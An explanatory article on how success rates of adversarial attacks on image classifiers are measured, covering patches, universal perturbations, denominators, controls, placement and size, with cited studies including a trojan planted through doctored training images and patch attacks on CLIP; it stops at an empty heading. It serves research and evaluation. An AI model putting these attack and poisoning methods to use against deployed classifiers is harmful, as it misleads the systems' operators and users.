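# How typical is an adversarial attack? Success rates over a class of images and the cost of finding attacks that work

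## What does it mean for an attack to be typical of a class?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers, programs that name the thing in a photograph, were among the first systems on which researchers demonstrated these attacks. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's top answer became "great white shark". They chose a baseball because their maps of the network's internal features had revealed a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark.

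The picture proves that this failure exists. It doesn't show how many other photographs of grey whales the same baseball would flip (i.e. push to a wrong answer), or how many other objects, sizes and positions someone would have to try to find one that works. The same picture could come from an attack that flips nearly all such photographs and was found on the first try, or from one that flips only this photograph and was found after thousands of tries. Carter and colleagues noted that they had so far shown only single examples, then ran a count, in which patches of this kind flipped about two images in five.

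### Classifiers and ImageNet

A classifier takes an image's pixel values and gives each class on a fixed list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its answer, or label, is the class with the highest probability. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the photograph "banana" with a probability of 97%. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took a new photograph, which VGG16 labeled "toaster" with a probability of 99%.

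An attack can also lower the probability of the right class without changing the top answer, which doesn't count as a flip. When an attack does cause a flip, the right class may still rank high on the list. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes a looser "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most confident ones, so a flipped image can still pass.

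The images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Most experiments use the smaller set from its annual recognition challenge, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. This set has 1,000 classes, and no class contains another, so "grey whale" is on the list and "animal" is not. The 2012 version has between 732 and 1,300 training images, 50 validation images and 100 test images per class. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers often test on the validation images instead, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) recently did. They then have 50 images per class on which to judge an attack, and each image accounts for two percentage points of the success rate.

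Those 50 images count as held out only if nobody has used them to train the model or to find, tune or select the attack.

Every ImageNet photograph also has exactly one true label, whatever else is in the frame, so results with pasted objects can be hard to judge. When Carter and colleagues enlarged the pasted baseball, the top answer changed again, from "great white shark" to "baseball", and it is debatable whether that is a mistake.

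### Kinds of attack

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They started from an image that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. The changes were hard to see, and in one figure the network labels every altered image "ostrich". Some writers still reserve the term for small changes like these. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation.

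A patch is a small picture inserted into an image, such as a baseball added to an image of the sea, and the change is visible. Because the baseball is itself a natural picture, adding it is a copy/paste attack. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not try to hide their patches, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and an attacker of such a system may not care whether the change shows.

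NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should output, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. For the whale, the source class (what the image truly shows) is "grey whale" and the target class is "great white shark". The enlarged baseball therefore fails as a targeted attack but succeeds as an untargeted one if "baseball" is accepted as a wrong answer. The same altered photograph counts as a failure (0) or a success (1) depending on which definition the experimenter chose beforehand.

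The other distinction is how many images an attack is made for. Szegedy and colleagues searched separately for each image, so their attacks are image-specific, meaning that each was made for one image and not claimed to work on others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead computed one faint pattern and added it, unchanged, to photographs of every class.

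A class-universal attack is one fixed attack meant to work on any image of the source class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term for trojans, flaws they planted in a classifier through doctored training images. One trojan made the classifier label wallets as orangutans whenever a green star appeared in the picture, and it worked on 98.0% of the validation images they tried. They also trained the classifier to ignore the star in pictures of anything else. When the term describes an attack found in an ordinary model, it doesn't imply that the attack fails on other classes.

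Because the definition includes "meant to", the baseball counts as a class-universal attack as soon as somebody pastes it into other images of grey whales, however badly it works there. Its class success rate is the share of the class's images that the one fixed attack flips. Calling an attack typical of a class means claiming that this share is high.

### A table of images and attacks

We can record the results in a table M, with a row for each image of the source class and a column for each candidate attack. The candidates are all the attacks that somebody tried, whether or not they worked. M(i, j) is 1 if attack j flips image i and 0 if it does not. The whale with its baseball corresponds to one cell, which holds a 1.

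The columns have to be fixed attacks for this to mean anything. A larger baseball, or the same baseball in another corner, is another column. (Some experimenters, Brown and colleagues among them, paste the patch at a random place in each image. A cell then records one random draw, and a second run might fill it differently.)

Suppose there are five images and five patches, where patch 1 flips only image 1, patch 2 flips only image 2, and so on.

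| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Does any patch work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Image 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Image 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Class success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |

Some patch fools every image, so an author could truthfully write that 100% of the class is vulnerable. Yet each patch has a class success rate of 20%, and none of them is typical of anything. The two claims that are easy to confuse here are:

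- For every image there is an attack: ∀i ∃j such that M(i, j) = 1.
- There is an attack for most images: ∃j such that M(i, j) = 1 for more than half of all i.

In the first claim the attacker picks the patch after seeing the image, but in the second the attacker must commit to a patch beforehand. Only the first claim is true of this table.

Suppose instead that patch 1 flips all five images and the other four patches flip none. Both claims are now true, although the table still has five 1s in its 25 cells. So whether both claims hold depends on how the 1s are arranged, which an overall average doesn't show.

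The first claim implies a minimum success rate for the best patch, but a low one. If each of n images has a 1 somewhere in its row, the table holds at least n ones. With K columns, the average column has at least n/K ones, so at least one patch must flip 1/K or more of the class. With five patches this minimum is 20%, which is exactly the success rate of the best patch in the table above. With 300 candidates it is a third of one percent. If the attacker can compute a new attack for each new image, K grows along with n and the minimum is too low to be useful.

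### Which part of the table a published number describes

Papers report several summaries of this table, often under the same name, "success". The last two columns below give each summary's value for the two five-by-five cases.

| Reported number | Summary of the table | Patch i flips only image i | Patch 1 flips all, the rest none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate or fooling ratio of one attack | average of one column | 20% for each patch | 100% for patch 1, 0% for the rest |
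| Share of images that some attack fools | share of rows with at least one 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Share of attacks that flip at least half the class | share of columns that average one half or more | 0% | 20% |
| Average success over all attacks | average of all cells | 20% | 20% |
| Whether an attack was found for this pair of classes | at least one 1 anywhere | yes | yes |

Szegedy and colleagues report a row summary: "for each sample, we have always managed" to generate an adversarial example. This is a strong result about the networks, but it is the first claim, not the second. Searching for a perturbation for each image fills in only the diagonal of the table. The other cells are untested, and so blank rather than 0, because the search does not require trying image 3's perturbation on image 4.

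The fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is a column average. They look for a perturbation v with P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, where k(x) is the classifier's label for image x. This means that adding v changes the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the second claim with 1 − δ in place of "more than half". On GoogLeNet, the same network design that the baseball fooled, one such pattern changed the label of 78.9% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used to compute it. But the rows of that column come from all 1,000 classes, so the overall figure should not stand in for the rate on grey whales. The pattern failed on the other 10,550 images, and at 50 images per class, those could be all the images from 211 classes. There is no reason to think the failures are that concentrated, but we can't rule it out from the overall figure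 alone.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) show how far apart the summaries can be in practice in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They automated the search for natural pictures that work as patches, ran it on 5,000 pairs of similar source and target classes, and kept ten pictures for each pair. In all but one pair, at least one picture flipped at least one image to the target class, which is the weakest summary in the table (a 1 anywhere). But of the 50,000 pictures they kept, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on half or more of the source images. A reader who saw one successful example from each pair would see nearly 5,000 examples and greatly overestimate how well a typical patch works.

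### Counting the columns

The simplest measure of search cost is the number of patches an attacker tries before finding one that works, which depends on what the attacker needs the patch to do. In the table where each patch flips one image, an attacker who only wants a fooled picture to show people can stop after the first patch, because every patch flips something. An attacker who needs to flip image 3, and tries the patches in random order, needs three tries on average and five at worst. An attacker who wants a patch that flips most of the class will try all five and find none. In the other table, that last search takes three tries on average and ends with a patch that flips every image.

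Few published pictures come with this number, but readers can sometimes work it out. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) designed copy/paste attacks by hand, including one in which a traffic light pasted onto pictures of bees makes the network classify them as flies. They state that they tried at most ten natural patches for every attack they show except one, and that the pictures shown are the 6 out of 50 on which the patch most increased confidence in the target class. Both the patch and the images were therefore selected from a larger set.

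The effort of a search can be measured in queries to the model as well as in columns. Filling in a column takes one query per image, so checking a candidate on all 50 validation images of a class takes 50 queries. The automated search of 2022 pasted 300 candidates into 50 images for each pair of classes, using 15,000 queries per pair before it kept its ten. NIST treats the number of queries as the main difficulty for attackers who can only send images to a model and read its answers, and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

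Carter and colleagues warn that not every pair of classes yields a patch like the baseball, and that some of the features on their maps have no effect when pasted in. So some patches failed on every image, but the paper does not say how many.

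## How is a success rate over a class calculated?

A class success rate is the share of images in the class that one fixed attack flips, but the experimenter still has to decide which images to count, which wrong answers to accept, what to subtract, and how large the patch should be and where to put it. In the example below, one run of one patch gives rates from 36% to as much as 74%, depending only on how the results are counted.

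Suppose someone pastes the same patch into 50 held-out photographs of grey whales to make a classifier label them "great white shark". Without the patch, the classifier labels 40 of the photographs correctly, 2 as great white sharks and 8 as something else.

| Label before the patch | Images | Target class after the patch | Any other label after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 40 | 17 | 23 (10 wrong, 13 still correct) |
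| Already the target class | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Otherwise wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Write s for the source class, t for the target class, k(x) for the classifier's label on image x, x′ for the same image with the patch on it, and #(...) for the number of images that meet a condition. With n = 50, the main variants are:

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw targeted rate | #(k(x′) = t) / n | 20/50 = 40% |
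| Targeted rate, not counting images already called the target | #(k(x′) = t and k(x) ≠ t) / n | 19/50 = 38% |
| Patched rate minus unpatched rate | [#(k(x′) = t) − #(k(x) = t)] / n | (20 − 2)/50 = 36% |
| Targeted rate among images first classified correctly | #(k(x) = s and k(x′) = t) / #(k(x) = s) | 17/40 = 42.5% |
| Fooling rate among images first classified correctly (untargeted) | #(k(x) = s and k(x′) ≠ s) / #(k(x) = s) | 27/40 = 67.5% |
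| Fooling rate among all images | #(k(x′) ≠ k(x)) / n | 60% to 72% |
| Error rate under the patch | #(k(x′) ≠ s) / n | 60% to 74% |

The last two are ranges because the counts don't give the final labels of seven images that started out mislabelled. None of the seven ended up labelled as a shark, but some may have kept their old label, moved to a new wrong one or, by luck, been labelled as grey whales.

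### Which images go in the denominator

An attack can't make the classifier wrong about an image it already misclassified, which is the usual reason for dividing by only the 40 images that the classifier got right before the attack. If all 50 were in the denominator and only changes from right to wrong counted, even a perfect attack would score 80%.

The drawback is that the denominator then depends on the classifier. Suppose one classifier recognises 45 of the 50 whales and another only 20. Their success rates are calculated over different photographs, and the weaker classifier's 20 are probably the easier ones. If the accuracy without the patch is also published, readers can convert the success rate to a share of all the images. A 67.5% success rate on the 80% of images that were classified correctly without the patch is 54% of all the images.

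A single paper can use different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attack methods on 16 classifiers. Its formulas divide untargeted successes by the number of images first classified correctly, but targeted successes by the total number of images. On the whale photographs, this gives an untargeted rate of 67.5% and a targeted rate of 40%. Because their denominators differ, subtracting one rate from the other does not give the share of whales that received a wrong label other than the target. The subtraction gives 27.5%, while the correct figure is 10 of the 40, or 25%.

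Images that the classifier already assigned to the target class raise a similar problem. Removing them only from the successes gives 19/50, or 38%, while removing them from the denominator as well gives 19/48, or 39.6%. A phrase like "excluding images already assigned to the target" could mean either.

When the test images come from many classes, some may already belong to the target class. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) leaves these images out. This makes no difference when all the images come from one other class, since no photograph of a grey whale, for example, has "great white shark" as its true label.

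### What counts as success

The widest gap in the example, between 42.5% and 67.5%, comes from whether any wrong label counts as a success. The gap can be far wider for real classifiers. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten patches, each with its own target class, and applied every patch to the same 5,000 ImageNet images. They built each patch from 20 other images, so the 5,000 were held out. They reported accuracy and targeted success separately, so readers can see whether lost correct answers changed to the target class or to other wrong classes.

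| Classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target is the top answer | Target is in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet (used in making the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacked images to resist them | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The patches lowered the specially trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points but almost never made it output their target class. They are therefore useless against this network for an attacker who wants a specific label, such as "banana", but modestly successful for one who wants any wrong label. On GoogLeNet, counting an attack as successful when the target ranks anywhere in the top five, rather than only first, raises the success rate from 9.0% to 32.6% with the same patches and images.

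A drop in accuracy can also understate the share of images that a patch breaks, because images that move from wrong to right offset some of those that move from right to wrong. In the whale example, the patch broke exactly 54% of the images, but accuracy fell from 80% to somewhere between 26% and 40%, a drop of 40 to 54 points.

The error rate under the patch is one of the looser definitions of success rate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula of this kind for attacks with a limit on the size of the change. It counts every image in the dataset that the classifier gets wrong within that limit. Images that the classifier got wrong before the attack also count as successes, so a patch with no effect would score 20% on the whale photographs.

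### The fooling rate and unseen images

The fooling rate goes back to a paper on universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posted in October 2016 and published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2017. They calculate their "fooling ratio" by comparing the classifier's labels before and after the perturbation, so they don't need the true labels. This means that a change from a wrong label to the right one also counts as fooling. That can't happen if the rate covers only images that the classifier first labelled correctly, because any change then gives a wrong label.

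Their paper also shows why the images have to be held out. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size if necessary. It repeats this over the whole set until the fooling rate on that set passes a chosen threshold. Because the algorithm runs until the rate on those images is high, that rate can't serve as evidence about other images.

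"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports success rates for patterns built from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, on both those images and unseen validation images. The GoogLeNet pattern fooled the network on 80.8% of the images used to build it and 78.9% of the unseen ones. Across six networks and two ways of measuring the size of the change, the rate was at most 2.4 percentage points lower on unseen images, and in a few cases it was slightly higher.

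Not every attack will carry over this well, and how well it does depends partly on how many images were used to build it. The GoogLeNet pattern built from only 500 images fooled a little over 30% of the validation set, much less than 78.9%. That is still striking, since 500 is fewer than the number of classes.

### What to subtract

The simplest baseline to subtract is the rate without any patch. In the example this gives 36%, two points less than the 38% that comes from ignoring images already classified as sharks. The patch changed the label of 19 photographs to shark and changed one from shark to something else, so the subtraction counts a net change of 18.

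This correction is tiny for two classes that the classifier rarely confuses. It matters when the classes look alike or when the attack rate is small. A classifier that spread its answers evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give any particular label to 0.1% of images without an attack. Two of the specially trained networks that Pintor and colleagues tested had a targeted rate of 0.3%, only three times that.

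A patch pasted over a whale's head may make the classifier fail only because it hides the head. Comparing results with the unpatched rate can't separate this effect from the effect of the patch's content, so the experimenter also pastes in a control patch of the same size, in the same place.

**Blank or random patches** show how much damage comes from covering part of the image. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), a paper on object detectors, calculates its success rate by comparison with white patches of the same size and location. A patch of random noise also tests whether any strong, unfamiliar texture would work. Pintor and colleagues tried randomly generated patches on 127 classifiers and found that accuracy under them was roughly a linear function of accuracy without a patch. The random patches therefore added little information beyond a classifier's ordinary accuracy. For changes spread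 over the whole image, the equivalent control is random noise of the same overall size. On the network CaffeNet, such noise changed 10% of labels, compared with 85% for the universal pattern of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

A harmless sticker, a natural picture unrelated to the target, tests whether any pasted object would work. This is the most important control for a copy/paste attack. If an orange of the same size caused just as many whale images to be classified as sharks, the baseball's red stitching would not be the cause.

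Using a picture of the target object, or a piece of it, as a control tests whether an attack works only because the classifier recognises that object. Brown and colleagues compared their "toaster" patch with a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) uses the same kind of control, a large picture of the target class pasted into the image.

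Iablochnikov and Rogachev attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches each of a set of written labels, with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels optimised to produce the label "cake". The patch succeeded on 81.1% of images, compared with 17.5% for a plain cake sticker used as a control. When they added text to both, the optimised patch stayed at 80.6% but the plain sticker rose to 49.3%, so the gap fell from about 64 points to about 31. A control should therefore contain every part of the attack except the part under test.

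The looser top-five definition nearly removes the gap between the patch and the plain sticker. On a larger version of CLIP that was not used to make the patch, the patch put "cake" among the top five labels for 88.4% of images, and the plain sticker did so for 85.4%. Without the sticker as a control, 88.4% would look like a very successful attack on a new model.

The meaning of a high control rate depends on the control. If noise works as well as the patch, the content of the patch doesn't matter, but the classifier still fails. If a picture of a shark pasted next to a whale produces "great white shark", the classifier has arguably not failed. A baseball could succeed less often than the picture of a shark and still be the more interesting attack, because an image of a whale and a baseball contains no shark.

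It is better to publish both the fooling rate and the control rate than only the difference between them. Suppose the classifier mislabels 6 of the 40 whales it first recognised when a noise patch is added. That control rate of 15% is 52.5 points below the fooling rate of 67.5%. An attack at 100% and a control at 47.5% would give the same difference, but the classifier would be very different.

### Where the patch goes

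A fixed patch can sit in thousands of positions. Let M(i, ℓ) be 1 if the patch flips image i from position ℓ, and 0 if it does not, with n images and L positions. There are at least three ways to turn these results into one rate:

| Choice of position | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Random for each image | (1/nL) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ M(i, ℓ) |
| The one position that works best for the whole class | max_ℓ (1/n) Σᵢ M(i, ℓ) |
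| The best position for each image separately | (1/n) Σᵢ max_ℓ M(i, ℓ) |

Each rate is at least as high as the one above it. If five positions replace the five patches that each flipped one image, the rates are 20%, 20% and 100%.

Random placement is common when researchers want a patch that works anywhere in a scene. Iablochnikov and Rogachev applied the patch to each image five times and averaged the results, so the success rate depends less on any one placement. Pintor and colleagues also rotated their patches by up to 22.5 degrees and kept them within 68 pixels of the centre in each direction, to avoid the edges of the image. The range of random placements can therefore differ between studies, and a patch near the centre is more likely to cover the object.

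In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) set out to map systematically how a patch's position affects its success. Their dataset, PatchMap, starts from the ten patches of Pintor and colleagues and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The design places each patch, without rotation, on a grid of 112 by 112 positions, two pixels apart, at sizes of 50, 25 and 10 pixels square. An attack succeeds if the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, gives any wrong label to an image that it classified correctly without the patch.

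For two of the patches at 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, the results were:

| Patch | Random position | Some position works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Plate" | 39% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar" | 32% | 94% |

So the "plate" patch is stronger if the attacker has to place it at random, and the "guitar" patch is stronger if the attacker can try every position on every image. Even at 10 by 10 pixels (0.2% of the image), a patch worked in at least one position on about 70% of images.

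These high figures need some care because the share of images with some working position probably rests on far fewer than 50,000 images. Kimhi and colleagues report over 150 million model runs in their abstract and 100 to 110 million in the text. The full design has about 19 billion placements (1.5 million combinations of image, patch and size, with a grid of 12,544 positions for each), so the runs cover less than 1% of it. Leaving out positions where the patch would hang over the edge explains only a small part of the difference. Even 150 million runs are enough for only about 12,000 complete grids.

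The paper also reports a gain of 8 to 13 percentage points from choosing the location, but this is not the gain from the best position. It comes from a rule. A separate program, trained to mark which pixels belong to objects, scores every pixel of the photograph, and the patch goes where it covers the most object. According to the text, the rule beats random placement by 8 points on average and beats the best of four preset positions by 13. In the results for the large "plate" patch on four normally trained networks, the average gain over random placement is closer to 6.5 points. On a network trained to resist attacks it is 3. (The preset positions did worse than random ones, so fixing the position in advance doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.)

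The rule for placing the patch uses the photograph but not the attacked classifier's output. An attacker can apply it to a new photo of a whale without any trials, so the patch and the rule together are still one fixed attack. Choosing the best of 12,544 positions is different because it requires running the classifier with the patch at each position. In the table of images and attacks, this search takes up 12,544 columns, and it succeeds on an image if any of those columns contains a 1 in that image's row.

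Kimhi and colleagues also measure the share of images that the patch flips from more than a fraction q of positions. At q = 0, this is the share of images with at least one working position. Its average over all q from 0 to 1 equals the success rate for a random position. Plotting this share against q shows whether a 39% rate comes from a patch that works from every position on 39% of images or from 39% of positions on every image.

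Position matters even more when the attacker can also redesign the patch. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, computing a new patch for every position on every image. With 6 by 6 pixel patches on 28 by 28 pixel images, they reached the target class on 45% of images. On those images, an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions worked. An attacker who had to use a random position would therefore succeed on about 3.5% of images. Both percentages describe image-specific attacks, so neither is a class success rate.

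Control patches have to be placed by the same rule as the attack patch. A patch over the object hides more of it than one in a corner, so a white square would also succeed more often there. If the attack is scored at the best of many positions, the control should be too.

### How large the attack is

Larger patches succeed more often, partly because they leave more room for the attack and partly because they cover more of the image. In *Suppress with a Patch*, the success rate never got above 50% for patches below 60 by 60 pixels, but it exceeded 90% for patches of 100 by 100 pixels, which covered 5.78% of the image. That comparison used only eight test images, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. For CLIP, doubling the side of the "cake" patch from 32 to 64 pixels raised its success rate from 48.5% to 81.1%, and the same change raised the plain cake sticker's rate from 5.7%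 to 17.5%.

For this reason, Brown and colleagues tested a range of patch sizes, each on 400 random images, and plotted success against size for both the attack and the control. The control is especially useful at large sizes, because the toaster picture becomes the main thing in the image as it grows, and at some point "toaster" is the correct answer.

When a faint change is spread over the whole image, researchers measure its size with a norm, usually either the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). They then choose a limit, ε, and report the success rate for changes no larger than ε.

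If the success rate counts only changes up to a single size limit, the choice of limit can decide which classifier looks more robust. Suppose the smallest change that fools classifier A has size 3 on each of four images, while for classifier B the sizes are 1, 1, 8 and 8. With a limit of 2, the success rate is 0% against A and 50% against B. With a limit of 5, it is 100% against A and still 50% against B.

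| Limit ε | Success against A | Success against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Classifier A looks safer than B at a limit of 2 but less safe at a limit of 5. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about how the classifiers compare.

Dong and colleagues found that the order of defences for real classifiers could change with the limit, and concluded that testing at one setting is not enough to show that one defence is more robust than another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that this still happens in standard rankings. When they varied the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. These experiments used image-specific attacks,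 but the problem is not limited to such attacks.

The remedy is to plot success against size. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change that an attack finds for image x, the curve is

S(ε) = #(d(x) ≤ ε) / n.

For an image-specific attack that looks for the smallest change, plotting the success rate against the size limit takes almost no extra computation. We sort the n sizes and count how many fall below each limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends continuing the curve until the attack succeeds on 100% of images. An attack with no limit on the change should always reach 100%, since it could replace the whole picture, so a success rate without a stated limit gives very little information.

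Testing one fixed attack takes more work because the experimenter has to scale the same pattern or patch to each size and run the classifier again, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for their universal pattern. The success rate also may not always rise with size. The enlarged baseball, for example, lost the targeted success that the smaller one had. Counting only the smallest size that works would miss such a drop.

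The curve can be reduced to one number, such as the area under the curve of the classifier's remaining accuracy. Cinà and colleagues point out that this area depends on the accuracy before the attack, so it does not allow a fair comparison between classifiers that start with different accuracies. For a single class with 50 images, it is easier to print the curve.

### What a reported rate must state

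- The source class, the number of images (which determines the margin of error), and whether they were held out.
- The denominator: all images or only those first classified correctly, and what happened to images already called the target.
- Whether success means the target class or any wrong label, and whether it has to be the top answer.
- The rates without a patch and with a control patch of the same size, under the same placement rule.
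- How the experimenter chose the position, and whether that choice used the classifier's answers on the test images.
- The size of the attack, preferably with results for several sizes.
- Whether the figure describes one fixed attack or an average over several patches or classifiers.

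## What happened when striking examples were tested on many images?

The baseball on the whale and the toaster sticker beside the banana are single pictures, but the researchers who published them also counted how often such attacks work. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, did the same for written words, such as dollar signs that made a model label a dog "piggy bank". The three tests differ in most of the choices that affect a success rate:

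| Test | Attack | Images | Source class | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carter and colleagues, 2019 | Natural pictures used as patches | 1,000 training images per patch | One class at a time | About 40% on average |
| Brown and colleagues, 2017 | Optimised patch | 400 test images per patch size | All classes mixed | Depends on patch size |
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | Written words | 1,000 validation images per text | All classes mixed | 36.4% to 95.4% |

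Carter and colleagues were the only ones to test one source class at a time, so only their test measures success rates for a class of images. All three tests used models that are now old, so their rates are not estimates for current models.

### Natural pictures suggested by a map

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues describe how they came to try a baseball. They took a million ImageNet training photographs, picked one small region of each at random, and recorded how strongly the units in one layer of GoogLeNet responded to it. They used a program to arrange the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and computed a synthetic picture that would produce roughly that average response. They also estimated how much each cell's responses raise or lower each class's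 score.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the cells from left to right by which class each one favours. When they compared sharks with grey whales, one synthetic picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. In a later layer, the same detector raised the scores of all sorts of balls, "baseball" most of all. They call features like this "multi-use" because one detector responds to things that look alike but are otherwise unrelated.

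Carter and colleagues found two more examples in the same way. The map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver" showed a round, shiny, metallic feature on the scuba side, which favoured "steam locomotive" even more strongly than "scuba diver". The network seems to use its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. For "frying pan" and "wok", the map showed noodles on the wok side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original label's score less than the other patches had. They thought this made sense because the noodles lay closer to the middle of the map. The map may therefore help predict how strong a patch will be, although three hand-picked photographs are little evidence for that.

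They then tested sets of ten patches, each including the one from the original example, on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the top answer to the target class on about 40% of images. This is an average over the patches, so the success rate of the baseball patch alone could be well above or below that.

When they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the success rate rose to about 1 in 2. It is unclear from their description whether they chose one corner and size for all the images, which would be a fixed attack tuned on the test images, or chose them separately for each image.

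The test images came from GoogLeNet's training set, and it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the success rate. GoogLeNet may classify images it was trained on more confidently than new ones, which would make those classifications harder to change. But the map that suggested the patches was also made from a million training images. The training set has at most 1.3 million (1,000 classes with up to 1,300 images each), so more than three quarters of the test images probably contributed to the map, which could make the patches work better on them than on new images. This second effect is probably small, because each photograph contributed very little to the map.

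Training images were a practical choice because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Testing the same patches on those 50 as well would have shown roughly whether the success rate carries over to unseen photographs.

Carter and colleagues used a patch of random noise as the control for each attack, but did not use an unrelated natural object. Since the detector responds to all sorts of balls, a tennis ball would be an informative comparison, as would an object that the map does not connect with sharks.

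They tested only one model, and they expected a more systematic search to find such patches more effectively than reading a map does. They write that optimised patches work "much more reliably", but they considered their own interesting because a person can design one from an understanding of what the network has learned. A later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, relies less on a person reading a map. It describes a way to mass-produce misleading images by exploiting units in CLIP that respond to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

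### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues did not start from a natural picture. They let an optimisation program choose the patch's pixels, and they built the demand for generality into what the program maximised:

average of log P(t | A(p, x, ℓ, r)) over x, ℓ and r

Here A(p, x, ℓ, r) is the image x with patch p pasted at position ℓ, rotated and resized according to r, and P(t | ...) is the probability the classifier gives to the target class t. The program draws images, positions, rotations and sizes at random and adjusts p to raise the average. A patch that works only on photographs of bananas, or only in one corner, has a low average. In the table of images and attacks, the program is looking for one column with as many 1s as possible, using images from every class.

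They tested patches from three versions of this procedure, along with the picture of a real toaster:

- a patch trained on five networks together and tested on the same five, with the success rate averaged over them;
- a patch trained and tested on a single network;
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on a fifth, which the program had never used.

Each point on the curves of success rate against patch size is an average over 400 images, with the patch placed at random positions. For the five-network patch, the average is also taken over the networks. The test on a fifth network is the hardest of the three because neither the images nor the classifier was used to make the patch.

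A patch that has to work on any image needs to be large. Brown and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier attack on 32 by 32 pixel images, which fooled the classifier on most of them by changing a single pixel, about 0.1% of the image. That attacker could choose a different pixel for each image and accept any wrong label. The toaster patch had to produce one particular label on images its makers had not seen, and it needed to cover much more of the picture to do this reliably.

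The curves don't give a class success rate, because 400 images can't include even one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The famous banana photograph also comes from a different test than the success-rate curves. Brown and colleagues computed the curves by inserting patches digitally, while the photograph shows a printed sticker on a real table. The photograph shows that a printed patch can work. They tried printed patches in a variety of scenes and made a video, but they did not report a success rate for them. They also tried the patch on a phone app that recognises objects, whose classifier they had not used to train the patch. It had some effect, but only when it took up a significant part of the image. They advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

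### Written words on ImageNet photographs

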